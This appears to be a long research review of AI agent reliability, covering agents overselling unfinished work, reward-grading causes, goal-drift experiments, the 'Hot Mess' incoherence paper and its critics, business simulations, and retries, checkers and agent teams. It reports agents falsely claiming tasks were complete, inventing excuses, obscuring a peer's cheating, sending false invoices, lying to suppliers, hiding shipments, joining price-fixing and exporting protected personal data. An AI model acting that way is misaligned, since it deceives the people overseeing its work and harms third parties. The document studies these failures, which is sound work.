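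The pass rates no longer reflect what the best agents can do. Grok 4.5 has a successor, and newer models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish some of METR's week-long tasks. The balance between time-outs and early exits may also have changed, since a faster agent is less likely to run out of time and has more time left in which to stop early.

### Overselling unfinished work

Neither benchmark measures what agents tell the people who rely on them. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt described how agents reported their work to him. He had mostly used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often on large, hard-to-check projects that ran without supervision. He wrote that on large, loosely specified tasks, Opus 4.5 fairly consistently left out part of the work and then claimed to have finished. It tended to skip the harder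 parts, and the long lists of achievements in its reports made the omissions hard to see.

In one case Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which lets a program do other things while it waits. He also wanted to be able to interrupt the program at various points. The model wrote asynchronous versions of most of the functions, but the program went on using the old ones. It added no way to interrupt the program and tested nothing. The existing tests still passed because they tested code that had not changed. In its report, the model called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had done the conversion, it said that it hadn't. He then told it to remove the old versions, but it didn't finish removing them and didn't mention that either.

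Greenblatt found that agents that hadn't finished usually admitted it when asked "did you complete the full instructions?" Another agent ran a script to set up some new computers and reported the job done, even though the script had printed errors. When asked later, it acknowledged that the script had failed. In a third case, several agents worked on the same problem in parallel, and one cheated to get a better score. The agent that merged their work described the different approaches without clearly pointing out the cheating, but identified it as soon as Greenblatt asked.

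These agents evidently had the information they needed to report accurately, unlike an agent that wrongly reports a task as finished because some of the requirements were hidden. A user can therefore often discover the problem by asking one question, but only if they think to ask it.

Preventing the behaviour was harder. Greenblatt instructed the model to resist its bias towards stopping early, but it often ignored the instructions. When he added a checklist, it invented excuses, such as time constraints that did not exist. He then set up the harness so that the model could stop only after writing that it had thoroughly completed the task, and it sometimes wrote this when it was false. Greenblatt says he hasn't seen Anthropic's models lie in a clear and obviously intentional way, which is hard to reconcile with that example, though he doubts that the models are consciously pursuing deception.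 His final setup, which included separate reviewers and smaller tasks, mostly controlled the problem but made the work slower and the results more bloated.

Greenblatt was describing his own experience and gave no count of how often each failure occurred. He noted that his way of working probably makes such failures more common and more visible. People who work closely with an agent on ordinary programming should see fewer of them. He also wrote that many people, especially employees of AI companies, think current systems are genuinely trying to do what they should. Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview, released to selected organisations that month, as its "best-aligned model" to date on almost every dimension it could measure. Greenblatt guessed that it was only somewhat better than its predecessors, partly because a company's tests may not cover the kind of work on which he saw the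 worst behaviour.

One reply to Greenblatt's essay reported similar conduct in AI Village, a public experiment with groups of agents, where agents had marked hacking exercises as complete without doing them. Another commenter expected automated AI safety research to contain a lot of cheating but also real progress. The essay *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* (2026) reports that many users say models constantly lie to them and cheat in their experiments, while many others say this never happens to them. It suggests that the two groups may use the models for different kinds of work. That would fit Greenblatt's account, and it would mean that no single rate of honest completion applies to every use of the same model.

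Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that the exact problems he described would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that they would be almost completely gone. He was more confident of improvement in agents stopping for no good reason than in agents overselling their work. But he thought similar behaviour was very likely to persist on tasks where even experts disagree about what counts as good work, including some AI safety research.

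### Where the habit comes from

One proposed cause is that training rewards work that looks finished. In reinforcement learning, a person, another model or a program grades each attempt. Suppose an attempt at the hardest part of a task fails visibly 30% of the time, but the grader detects a missing part only 20% of the time. If both faults lose the same number of points, leaving that part out earns a better average score than trying it. Greenblatt guesses that something like this happened on tasks that were hard to check, which would explain why the models skipped the difficult parts without reporting it.

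Aditya Singhal, who works on agents at Amazon, told Nolan that human graders were biased towards longer answers because they looked more thorough. That bias alone would teach a model to write more without necessarily doing more, as in the long lists of achievements in Greenblatt's examples. Scoring mistakes can have a similar effect. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* cites an Epoch AI audit that found errors in about a third of the official solutions to FrontierMath, a carefully made set of mathematics problems. A model trained on a problem with a wrong official answer could earn the reward only by giving that answer. The audit shows that good graders are hard to build, but it did not test whether bad ones cause agents to stop early.

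A second possible cause is pressure to save computation. Long answers use more of it, so developers also train models to be brief, and Singhal thinks that pushing this too far leads them to do less than users ask. Yoshua Bengio gave Nolan much the same explanation. Greenblatt adds that some models may have learned during training that long runs were risky, because the harness cut them off when they reached their token limit. Opus 4.5 often finished just before its limit of 200,000 tokens. Opus 4.6 has a limit of a million and tended to stop between 500,000 and 700,000, which fits the idea less well. The GPT-5.6 Sol run that stopped after 11 pages was far from its limit, so avoiding the limit can be only part of the explanation. A developer could test the effect of training for brevity by training two copies of a model, one with a penalty for length and one without, but neither Greenblatt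 nor the experts in Nolan's article cite such a test.

Product settings are a better-supported explanation, because a company can compare how a product behaves before and after changing them. AMD director Stella Laurenzo audited nearly 7,000 Claude Code sessions and reported that the model cut its reasoning short, avoided responsibility and chose the easiest or fastest action over the best one. Anthropic blamed several changes to the product, including the bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning and an attempt to make the model more concise, which had accidentally made it lazy.

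The audit is much larger than any single user's anecdotes, though it came from one demanding group of programmers. Anthropic knew exactly what it had changed, which makes its explanation more credible, but it has a commercial interest in blaming settings it can reverse instead of the model. Product changes can't be the full explanation, since complaints about lazy chatbots go back to 2023 and Greenblatt saw similar behaviour in harnesses he had built or modified himself. Together with the Codex rerun, the case shows that product settings and harnesses can make an agent much more or less persistent, but it doesn't show why the underlying tendency exists.

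In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (October 2026), Dang, Just and Jia report the most direct experiment on training. They trained four versions of the small model Qwen3-8B to imitate about 59,400 jobs completed by a stronger model. The versions differed only in how much of each job they were trained on: the first 4K, 8K, 12K or 16K tokens. They then gave each version eight attempts at every task in a standard test of command-line work.

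| | 4K | 8K | 12K | 16K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 78 | 97 | 111 | 110 |
| Tasks solved at least once | 24 | 25 | 29 | 26 |
| Successes after an error | 61 | 72 | 82 | 83 |
| Repairing an old Fortran program | 2 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Fixing a web scraper | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

The model trained on only the beginning of each job had few examples of its teacher recovering from a mistake, because recovery tends to come later. When working on the web scraper, a program that collects data from websites, it noticed the bug but dismissed it as acceptable, or edited the final report instead of fixing the data. The models trained on more of each job were more likely to diagnose an error and try again. The rise from 78 to 111 successes is far larger than the variation between repeated tests, which is good evidence that training examples can determine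 whether an agent gives up. But leading companies train much larger models in more complicated ways, and the experiment did not test grading or penalties for length.

### When carrying on makes things worse

Increasing the amount of each job used in training from 12K to 16K hardly changed the number of successes, but the average successful run grew from 10.8 to 12.7 steps. Dang and colleagues describe the 16K model as over-persistent. In its failed attempts at the web scraper, it often wrote a working script, noticed a small formatting problem, and then either kept correcting it or introduced a new error that broke the script.

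Extra effort could plausibly do harm this way, but the evidence for it is weak. If the 8K and 16K models were equally good at the web scraper task, all three failures would still come from the 16K model one time in ten by chance, and the researchers chose this example from dozens of tasks. The 12K model succeeded three times, fewer than either of the others, although its runs were about as short as the 8K model's. Between the 12K and 16K models, successes rose on 11 tasks and fell on 13. One of the 11 was the Fortran program, which always fails at first and has to be repaired, so the extra persistence may have helped there.

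A different training schedule partly avoided the trade-off. Dang and colleagues first trained a model on the 8K versions and then continued with longer examples, which raised the number of successes at 16K from 110 to 123. Using only the three quarters of the longer examples that were most predictable to the partly trained model raised it to 126, so most of the improvement came from training in two stages. On a task to build a simple web server, the agent both stopped sooner and succeeded more often. With a similar selection of half the examples, its average run fell from 14 steps to 8, and its successes rose from four out of eight to seven.

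Larger models can also do extra work without making more progress. In Li and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4 took an average of 302 steps per task and passed one task, while GPT-5.5 took 208 and passed seven. Hy3 took 435 and also passed only one. Weaker models may need more steps because they make more mistakes, so these figures don't prove that the extra steps caused the failures. When Greenblatt tried to keep Opus 4.6 from stopping early, his most thorough checklist seemed to make the results worse overall, because the model spent too long on unproductive checks. Without it, the model skipped parts of the task, and he found no instructions that reliably produced something in between.

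*Simulated Users & Sad AIs* suggests that some agents won't stop because, during much of their training, there may be no user they can tell that they are stuck. Reporting the problem then earns no reward, while another attempt might, so the model learns to keep trying. Developers can add impossible tasks and reward the model for saying they are impossible, but most of these are probably easy to recognise, such as a request to edit a file that doesn't exist. If training never includes tasks that turn out to be impossible only after millions of tokens of work, the model may learn to admit defeat early or not at all. This persistence can also lead agents to break rules.

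The essay has no direct evidence that companies' training tasks have this flaw. But its idea is compatible with Greenblatt's, although one explains agents that never stop and the other agents that stop too soon. A model could learn to skip work when its grader is unlikely to notice, and to keep working indefinitely when only a passing test earns a reward.

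## Losing track of the goal

Even an agent that never stops early can drift from its goal by forgetting an instruction, replacing the goal with a similar one, or acting at random.

Agents often forget a standing rule because the harness summarizes older material and leaves the rule out. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) found that agents reliably obeyed a rule while it was in their context and broke it once a summary had dropped it. The effect was 8.3 times larger for a company's own policies than for basic safety norms, probably because models also learn the safety norms in training. Copying the rules word for word into the new record took about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero, though Chen also describes cases where this fails.

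*7 AI models ran real businesses* (Bottleneck Labs, 2026) describes a possible case of an agent replacing its goal. An agent running Qwen 3.8 had $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. It sent so many emails that its providers blocked them, so it switched to invoices and billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. It earned nothing, and the researchers voided the invoices. The agent seems to have shifted from earning money to asking for it, although a swindler still trying to make money might have done the same.

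The original *Vending-Bench* (2025), in which agents ran a simulated vending machine, shows behaviour closer to random. With the same instructions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in the test, managed the business very well in some runs and failed badly in others. A failing agent typically got a fact wrong, for example by believing that an order had already arrived, and then went off on a tangent or abandoned the business.

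Forgetting a goal or behaving randomly would tend to disrupt a long harmful plan, whereas replacing the goal with another could start one. These failures are hard to tell apart while an agent is working. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that drift builds up gradually from actions that each look reasonable. Agents also have to break a large goal into smaller ones and revise them, which makes drift harder to distinguish from adaptation. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) found several proposed measures of goal drift but no agreed criterion.

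### The "Hot Mess" paper

The best-known attempt to measure how much of AI failure is random comes from Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a project of Anthropic's fellowship programme. They asked whether very capable AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal, or by being "a hot mess" whose actions serve no goal at all. To find out, they ran each model on the same question many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

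error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one. Variance is how widely its results scatter around that average. Incoherence is the total variance across all questions divided by the total error. It runs from 0, when the model makes the same mistakes every time, to 1, when its mistakes are entirely random.

Suppose three agents each write a program many times, and ten tests check the program.

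| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Passes the same six tests every time | Passes each test in 60% of runs | Passes each test in 90% of runs |
| Bias² | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Error | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Incoherence | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Agent B averages 0.6 on each test, 0.4 short of a perfect 1, so its squared bias is 0.4², or 0.16. Its variance is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. Agents A and B fail equally often, but A always fails in the same way.

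The researchers measured coding agents in much the same way, using SWE-bench, a set of real software problems with tests. They also used two sets of multiple-choice questions, GPQA (advanced science) and MMLU (general knowledge), and a set of questions about AI safety. For the multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula based on the probability a model assigns to each answer, and two other versions gave similar results. The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025.

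Incoherence rose with the length of the work in every setting. Errors were more random on questions that a model reasoned about for longer and on coding tasks that took it more actions. Even on the same question, runs in which a model happened to reason for longer than its median were much more incoherent than shorter runs, though about equally accurate. Instructing models to reason for longer had a smaller effect, and slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers to the same question also reduced incoherence, but an agent usually can't average actions it has already taken.

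Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between intelligence and incoherence inconsistent. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on every group of MMLU questions. Their errors became less random on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed level or rose, and the trend was noisy. In a toy experiment, the researchers trained small models to copy, step by step, a program that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Larger models got closer to the lowest point, but their bias fell faster than their variance, so a larger share of the remaining error was random. In a survey, one group of people ranked AI models, animals, famous humans and organisations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The paper concludes only that making models larger is unlikely to remove incoherence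 by itself.

"The Hot Mess of AI" suggests that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. In its example, an AI system means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the reactor melts down. A model may still pursue a wrong goal consistently if developers reward the wrong thing in training, so the paper argues for relatively more research on reward hacking and badly specified goals. If the paper is right, the power-seeking argument is somewhat weaker.

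### What critics made of it

The measure differs from what most people mean by incoherence. By this measure, Agent C in the table is the most incoherent of the three, but it is also by far the most reliable. One critic imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a squared bias of 0.000001, which would almost never be wrong but would have an incoherence of 99.9%. A broken model that gives the same wrong answer to everything would score 0, the lowest possible incoherence. Another critic pointed out that good players of many games deliberately vary their moves.

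One of the paper's authors accepted part of this, agreeing that "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for superintelligent AI. The author suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name, and the revised text mostly uses "error-incoherence". But the author maintained that a model with high variance and low bias is safer than the reverse, because any unwanted goal it pursues is less likely to be the same across copies or over time. In the author's view, companies are working hard to reduce the total error, but not to change how it divides into bias and variance.

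The claim about consistency over time goes beyond what the paper measured. Ten copies of an agent could each pick a different forbidden project and pursue it steadily for a month. Their incoherence would be high because the copies disagree, even though each one kept to its plan. The author acknowledged that the consistency of errors within a single run is a separate question, which the team had not studied. Differences between runs do matter for a plan that passes from copy to copy, since each copy would need to have the same goal.

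Difficulty may also explain the link between length and incoherence, because models reason for longer about harder questions. Comparing runs on the same question was meant to rule this out, and it partly does. However, a critic suggested that on many questions a short argument can plausibly lead to only one or two of the answers, while a long one can lead to any of them. Longer runs would then give more varied answers because of the questions, regardless of the model. The correlation still looks solid, and it may be enough for a rough forecast if long tasks also tend to be hard, but it isn't good evidence that working longer makes a model less coherent.

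Critics also objected to the emphasis on cases where larger models were more incoherent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, for example, incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions. The author replied that incoherence clearly rose with size in two of the three main comparisons. Those two were the toy experiment and the survey of opinions, which provide little evidence about the models people use.

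Another objection was that the measure combines failures with different causes. An agent may lose sight of a warning it read earlier, fail to look for one, or see it and go ahead anyway. The critic proposed repeating the warning just before the decision, then giving the agent an easy way to ask for more information, and attributed any remaining failures to the agent's values. The critic expected losing sight of the warning to be the most common cause on long tasks, but had not run the test. Chen's copied rules are a test of the first change, repeating the text, and their success supports the idea that some apparent drift occurs only because text is missing.

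One of the paper's defenders argued that if training had produced a powerful planner with the wrong goal, its failures should be consistent, since a planner that knows the best route to its goal has little reason to choose a different one each time. Random errors would therefore be evidence against such a planner. The defender thought this evidence extremely weak, which seems right, because a wrong answer to a science question usually reflects ignorance rather than a wrong goal. The defender also said that a deceptive model would show up as bias because it would consistently bring about an unwanted outcome, but such a model might behave well for as long as anyone was measuring it.

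### Giving an agent a goal and pushing against it

Experiments on goal drift follow an agent through a single run, so they give more direct evidence about long plans. Rauno Arike and three co-authors described an influential early one in *Technical Report*. Their agents managed a portfolio for an invented firm, with instructions either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies they invested in. The agents then received news articles and emails from clients and employees that pushed them towards the opposite goal without ordering them to change. The drift score was the fall in the share of the budget invested in stocks that fit the assigned goal. If that share was 80% without pressure and 60% with it, the score was 0.2.

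When the instructions simply stated the goal, the four models scored 0.51 to 0.93 if the goal was to pursue profit and 0.25 to 0.37 if it was to cut emissions. Telling the models to ignore everything else reduced drift considerably. Messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, qualities that developers train into models.

In a harder version, agents were told to pursue profit for a while as a step towards cutting emissions, then switch back. The longer the first phase lasted, the more the agents drifted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds of trading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never made a wrong investment in 240 runs, some with a first phase of more than 90,000 tokens. After the longest first phases, though, it sometimes failed to sell a few old holdings. Other agents were also more likely to keep the wrong stocks than to buy more of them.

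To find out why, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with one repeated token, which kept the distance from the original instructions but removed the agent's past behaviour. Drift mostly disappeared. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own replies with random strings, drift rose with the number of replies. This suggests that the agents were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour rather than forgetting a distant instruction, but most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

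Newer models resist this kind of pressure much better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the trading test with models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Apart from GPT-4o mini, which they included for comparison, every model showed essentially no drift over 30 rounds.

The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction and generally went further. Some of the others stated the correct goal but did not fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently, and when the takeover followed a long period of legitimately pursuing the other goal, only GPT-5.1 did. In another test, the researchers reversed the goal in the instructions partway through. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5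 kept pursuing the old one. Almost every run followed one goal or the other completely.

The problem was smaller in a simulated emergency room, where agents had to put insured patients first while messages urged them to treat the sickest first. Most models recovered fully after taking over from a drifting agent, perhaps because sorting a queue is simpler than trading. Goal stability is not always desirable, since a perfectly stable agent in this test left critically ill patients waiting.

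The clearest evidence about the direction of drift comes from Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*. They gave coding agents 12 jobs in a row and a rule that favoured one value over another. One rule required the agent to save time by skipping a repeated security check. The code contained comments against the rule, ranging from a colleague's friendly tip to a warning from the legal department. GPT-5 mini followed the rule in every run at first, but by the ninth job it was breaking the rule in all ten runs. When the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed, it hardly drifted.

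GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 also drifted towards privacy much more readily than away from it. Grok Code Fast 1 went the other way, and under pressure it sometimes exported personal data it was supposed to anonymise. Most of the agents moved towards values they had probably learned in training, so their behaviour was not random. However, the codebases were small, and all three pairs of values involved security or privacy. The agents also saw more arguments as the jobs went on, so drift may have increased because of repeated persuasion rather than the length of the run.

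### Running a business for a year

The trading tests lasted a few dozen rounds, whereas business simulations last for thousands of messages. In the original *Vending-Bench*, breakdowns were not directly related to the model's memory filling up and losing the start of the run, since agents generally stagnated well after that point.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the successor to *Vending-Bench*, gives an agent $500 and a simulated year to make as much money as it can. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and models write 60 to 100 million tokens on average. Suppliers may cheat or go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The harness provides notes and reminders, and the agent is told explicitly that only the final bank balance counts. The best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year with no sign of getting worse.

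Scores have risen quickly. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026), GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515 and Grok 4.7 averaged $10,537, while the earlier Grok 4.3 had made $35. By one calculation a good strategy would earn about $63,000, so the agents could still make much better business decisions, even if they no longer break down. Small differences between models mean little. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) notes that language models write the suppliers' replies, so chance affects every run.

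The agents' misconduct was often just as steady. On day 200 of one run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged these lower amounts. Grok 4.7's notes, which it could reread later, included a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Opus 5 proposed or joined price-fixing schemes in all six of its games against other agents. Opus 5.5 considered such schemes about thirty times and rejected them every time. Lying to suppliers served the goal in the instructions, so it was not drift, but it shows that an agent can keep pursuing a goal in a harmful way for a simulated year.

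According to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the simulation and recalled details from a paper about it. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and customers' complaints for exam questions. It also placed only small orders, so it missed wholesale discounts, and it finished 12th. Its suspicion lasted all year, so this too was a consistent pull rather than a random one. The suspicion also means the simulation may be a poor guide to how such a model would run a real business.

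AI agents have done badly at running real businesses so far. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, from December 2026, three models each started five companies, and all 15 lost money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company had $1,000 and ran for 77 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra's companies did best, losing $89 on average, and they sold nothing and spent little. Fable 5.2's companies made 11 sales but lost about $203 each. In the 72-hour test that produced the false invoices, Bottleneck Labs found that almost every agent chose to sleep for most of the test, one for more than 40 hours straight. These agents earned no revenue, but idling is a failure of persistence, and three days is too short to show whether they would have kept the same goal for months.

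### Scattered or consistent?

Over a long enough task, small consistent errors take an agent further off course than larger random ones. Suppose each step knocks an agent off course by a random amount of typical size 1, plus 0.05 in a constant direction. The random errors partly cancel, so after n steps they add up to about √n, while the constant error adds up to 0.05n. After 100 steps, the random part is about 10 and the constant part is 5. They are equal at about 400 steps, and after 10,000 the random part is about 100 and the constant part is 500. An agent that checks its course would do better, but the example shows why finding mostly random errors on tests of limited length isn't enough to predict what happens over months.

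In experiments that follow agents through a run, they usually drift towards whatever the surrounding messages urge, towards values from training, or towards what they were already doing. Random breakdowns like those that ruined early vending businesses have become much rarer among the best models. Drift is therefore weak protection against a long harmful plan. Because agents tend to continue existing patterns, a plan already in the record can persist even after a different model takes over. Trained values could pull an agent away from such a plan, but results from Grok Code Fast 1 show that they do not always pull towards safety.

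Goal stability may be the part of the diligence premise that current agents come closest to meeting, at least when someone has written the goal down for them. In all these experiments, the agent could reread its goal in its instructions unless a summary had removed it. An agent with a secret aim would have to keep notes that people might find, or arrive at the same aim again each time it started. The "Hot Mess" experiments offer a little evidence on the second possibility, because Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time researchers asked it the same question about disconnecting it. That model dates from 2025, and the result might be quite different for a newer one.

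## Whether retries, checks and teams can make up for an unreliable agent

Most of the risk arguments only require the whole system, including the models, the harness and any people who help, to be diligent. A group of agents could carry out a long project even though each agent soon stops, just as a factory can run day and night with nobody working more than eight hours.

Persistence is the easiest part of diligence to supply from outside the agent. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a harness that is little more than an endless loop. Whenever a session of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ended, the loop started another with the same instructions. Without the loop, Carlini writes, the model might solve part of a long problem but would eventually stop and wait for a reply. The agents got through nearly 2,000 sessions in two weeks, although one accidentally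 shut down the program running its own loop. Restarting an agent doesn't make its work correct, so reliability has to come from something else.

### Ten attempts with a perfect checker

If an agent completes a task with probability p, and its attempts fail independently of each other, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

An agent with a half-life of 8 hours and a falling hazard rate has about a 16% chance of completing a 40-hour task. Ten attempts raise the chance of at least one success to 1 − 0.84^10, or about 83%, and the first success takes about six attempts on average. This calculation is only useful if the attempts fail independently and a checker recognises every correct result and rejects every wrong one. Under those conditions, more attempts can make up for the agent's unreliability at a higher cost.

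Failures are usually strongly correlated. Suppose the agent succeeds 90% of the time on a tenth of all projects, half the time on another 14%, and never on the rest. Its average success rate is still 16%, but with ten attempts at each project it completes only about 24% of them.

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, measured how much retries help coding agents. They took 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests from the histories of 140 software projects. The agent handled each request in a fresh conversation, building on the code left from earlier requests. Hidden tests graded the work, but the agent never learned the results. Averaged over ten models, a single attempt produced a fully working project 51% of the time, and at least one of eight attempts did so for 71% of the chains. If failures had been independent, at least one of eight attempts would have succeeded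 for at least 98% of the chains, even with the weakest model.

Switching to a different model didn't help much either. All ten models failed at the first attempt on the same 16% of the chains, or about 45 chains. If the models had failed independently, the expected number of chains on which all ten failed would have been less than one.

Letting several models vote also works poorly when they make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of its multiple-choice questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but the models that were wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. Using better models may make this worse, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely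 to agree with each other when both were wrong.

### When the checker makes mistakes

Now suppose the attempts are independent again, but the checker lets a wrong result through with probability b. The harness stops at the first result that passes. The chance that this result is correct is

p / (p + (1 − p)b)

With p at 16% and a limit of ten attempts, the effort ends as follows.

| Chance that a wrong result passes | Correct result | Wrong result accepted | Nothing accepted |
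|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 0 | 17% |
| 2% | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| 10% | 62% | 32% | 6% |
| 50% | 28% | 72% | Almost never |

A checker that misses one error in ten still spoils a third of these efforts, because it has to catch a long series of failures before a success comes up. Extra attempts don't solve the problem either. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), the share of false positives rose as models got more attempts at programming problems. The models solved the easy problems within a few attempts, and on the hard ones that remained, code that passed the tests was more likely to be wrong. When the researchers penalized wrong code that passed, further attempts soon did more harm than good.

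Agents are poor at checking code. When Cuadron and Gupta asked models whether a finished implementation was correct, without saying who had written it, the models were right 53% of the time. If such a reviewer is as likely to reject a correct result as to accept a wrong one, its approval raises the chance that a result is correct only from 16% to about 18%.

A reliable outside signal helped much more. After each failed request, Cuadron and Gupta sent the agent a message that verification had failed and gave it one chance to repair the code. The share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%, with gains of 1 to 22 points depending on the model. This message didn't identify the fault. With it, agents fixed a tenth to a third of their mistakes, compared with a quarter to a half when the message named the failing test. The repairs also raised, by 3 to 9 points, the share of chains in which a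 later change broke a test that had passed. Still, an unrepaired error roughly doubled the failure rate of the next request, while a repaired one did no further harm.

Agents judge their own work better on some other tasks. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, had five models research obscure questions on the web and state their confidence at every step. When a successful run was randomly paired with a failed one, the successful run had the higher final confidence about 85% of the time. It is probably easier to check that a named headmaster fits every clue in a question than that a program handles every case. Halfway through, however, no signal did better than 60%, against 50% for guessing. Agents often changed direction (8.5 times per run on one set of questions), so their early doubts were about searches they later abandoned. Restarting after a doubtful finish worked better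 than interrupting a run, so a harness often has to let a failing run finish before it can detect the failure.

Tests that people write can be wrong too. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) audited one test suite for coding agents and found 28 defects. Most made the tests reject correct work, and two made them accept incorrect work. In all but one case, the researchers had first blamed the model.

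When people check an agent's work, the time they spend can cancel the benefit of retrying. If an agent succeeds 16% of the time at a task that would take a person 40 hours, it will need about six attempts on average. If reviewing each attempt takes a fifth as long as doing the task, the reviewers will spend about 50 hours, more than a person would need to do the task. Retries suit software and mathematics, where programs can do much of the checking, better than work that depends on judgment, where such checks are mostly missing.

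### Splitting the work

Checking is more useful before mistakes can spread. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right almost never completes 1,000 in a row. Suppose the harness checks the work every 20 steps, that a check takes as much work as 5 steps and is always right, and that the agent repeats any block that fails. A block succeeds 82% of the time, so the agent needs 1.22 attempts at each on average, and the whole task takes about as much work as 1,530 steps. Checking more or less often would increase that total, through either extra checks or extra repeated steps.

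In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) derived a formula for the best interval between checks. In experiments with GPT-6 Astra, its predictions matched the most efficient interval at every level of checking overhead they tried. But a program checked each block, and they did not count its work as a model call. They also proved that without any feedback on correctness, the number of calls needed for a reliable result can grow faster than the task's length, because the harness has to sample each stage more often to keep one early mistake from ruining everything after it.

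Splitting a task among fresh agents is arguably worse than leaving it to one agent. If the hazard rate falls as an agent works, each fresh agent starts at the high early rate. For example, the agent with an 8-hour half-life has a 16% chance of completing 40 hours of work. If five such agents do 8 hours each, each has a 50% chance of success, so all five succeed only 3% of the time.

The sums are correct but leave out checks between the pieces. With a perfect check after each 8-hour piece, each piece takes two attempts on average, and the project takes about 80 hours of work. A single agent that must restart the full 40 hours after each failure needs about 250 hours.

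The argument also assumes that an individual agent becomes steadier as it works, but the apparent fall in the hazard rate may come only from mixing easy projects with hard ones. Suppose an easy project has a constant hazard rate and a half-life of 40 hours. Each 8-hour piece would succeed 87% of the time, and all five would succeed 50% of the time, as often as one agent doing the whole project. If early steps are harder in longer tasks, as they were in arithmetic chains given to small models, then splitting the work helps even without checks.

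The argument might still hold because the pieces are hard to fit together. A new agent doesn't know why its predecessor chose one design over another unless someone wrote down the reason, and agents working at the same time can undo each other's work.

### Software built by teams of agents

Carlini's agents had to solve both problems. Sixteen of them worked in parallel on a compiler, which translates code written in the language C into instructions a processor can run. Each agent claimed a task by putting a file in a shared folder, and left notes on progress and failed approaches for later sessions. They produced 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. The compiler could build the core of the Linux operating system for three families of processors, and it passed 99% of the tests in most standard suites.

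Carlini put most of his own effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. He wrote that the checker had to be "nearly perfect", or Claude would solve the wrong problem. When the agents moved from separate tests to building Linux, all 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes, so 16 agents were no better than one. Carlini solved this by having his harness compile most of the Linux files with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with the new one, so that each agent could look for bugs in different files. This was possible only because a working compiler already existed, and there is rarely an equivalent for a new product and never one for a new scientific theory.

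The compiler had serious faults. It relied on GCC for one part of starting Linux on common PC processors, because its own version took up more than 60 kilobytes and the limit was 32. Two other components were still buggy, and the programs it produced ran less efficiently than GCC's with all optimisations off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these limitations but did not fully succeed, and new features frequently broke old ones. Opus 4.6 is several generations old, so newer agents would probably get further.

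Coordination matters as much as the number of agents. At the software company Cursor, Lin (2026), in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, had an old and a new harness each rebuild the database program SQLite from 835 pages of documentation. In the new one, some agents only planned and others only carried out small pieces of the plan. Lin suspects that this works because no agent has to keep both the overall goal and the details in view. The agents didn't know about the tests used to score them. After four hours, the new harness passed 73% to 85% of the tests, depending on the models, while the old one passed 11% to 77%. Every version of the new harness later reached 100%.

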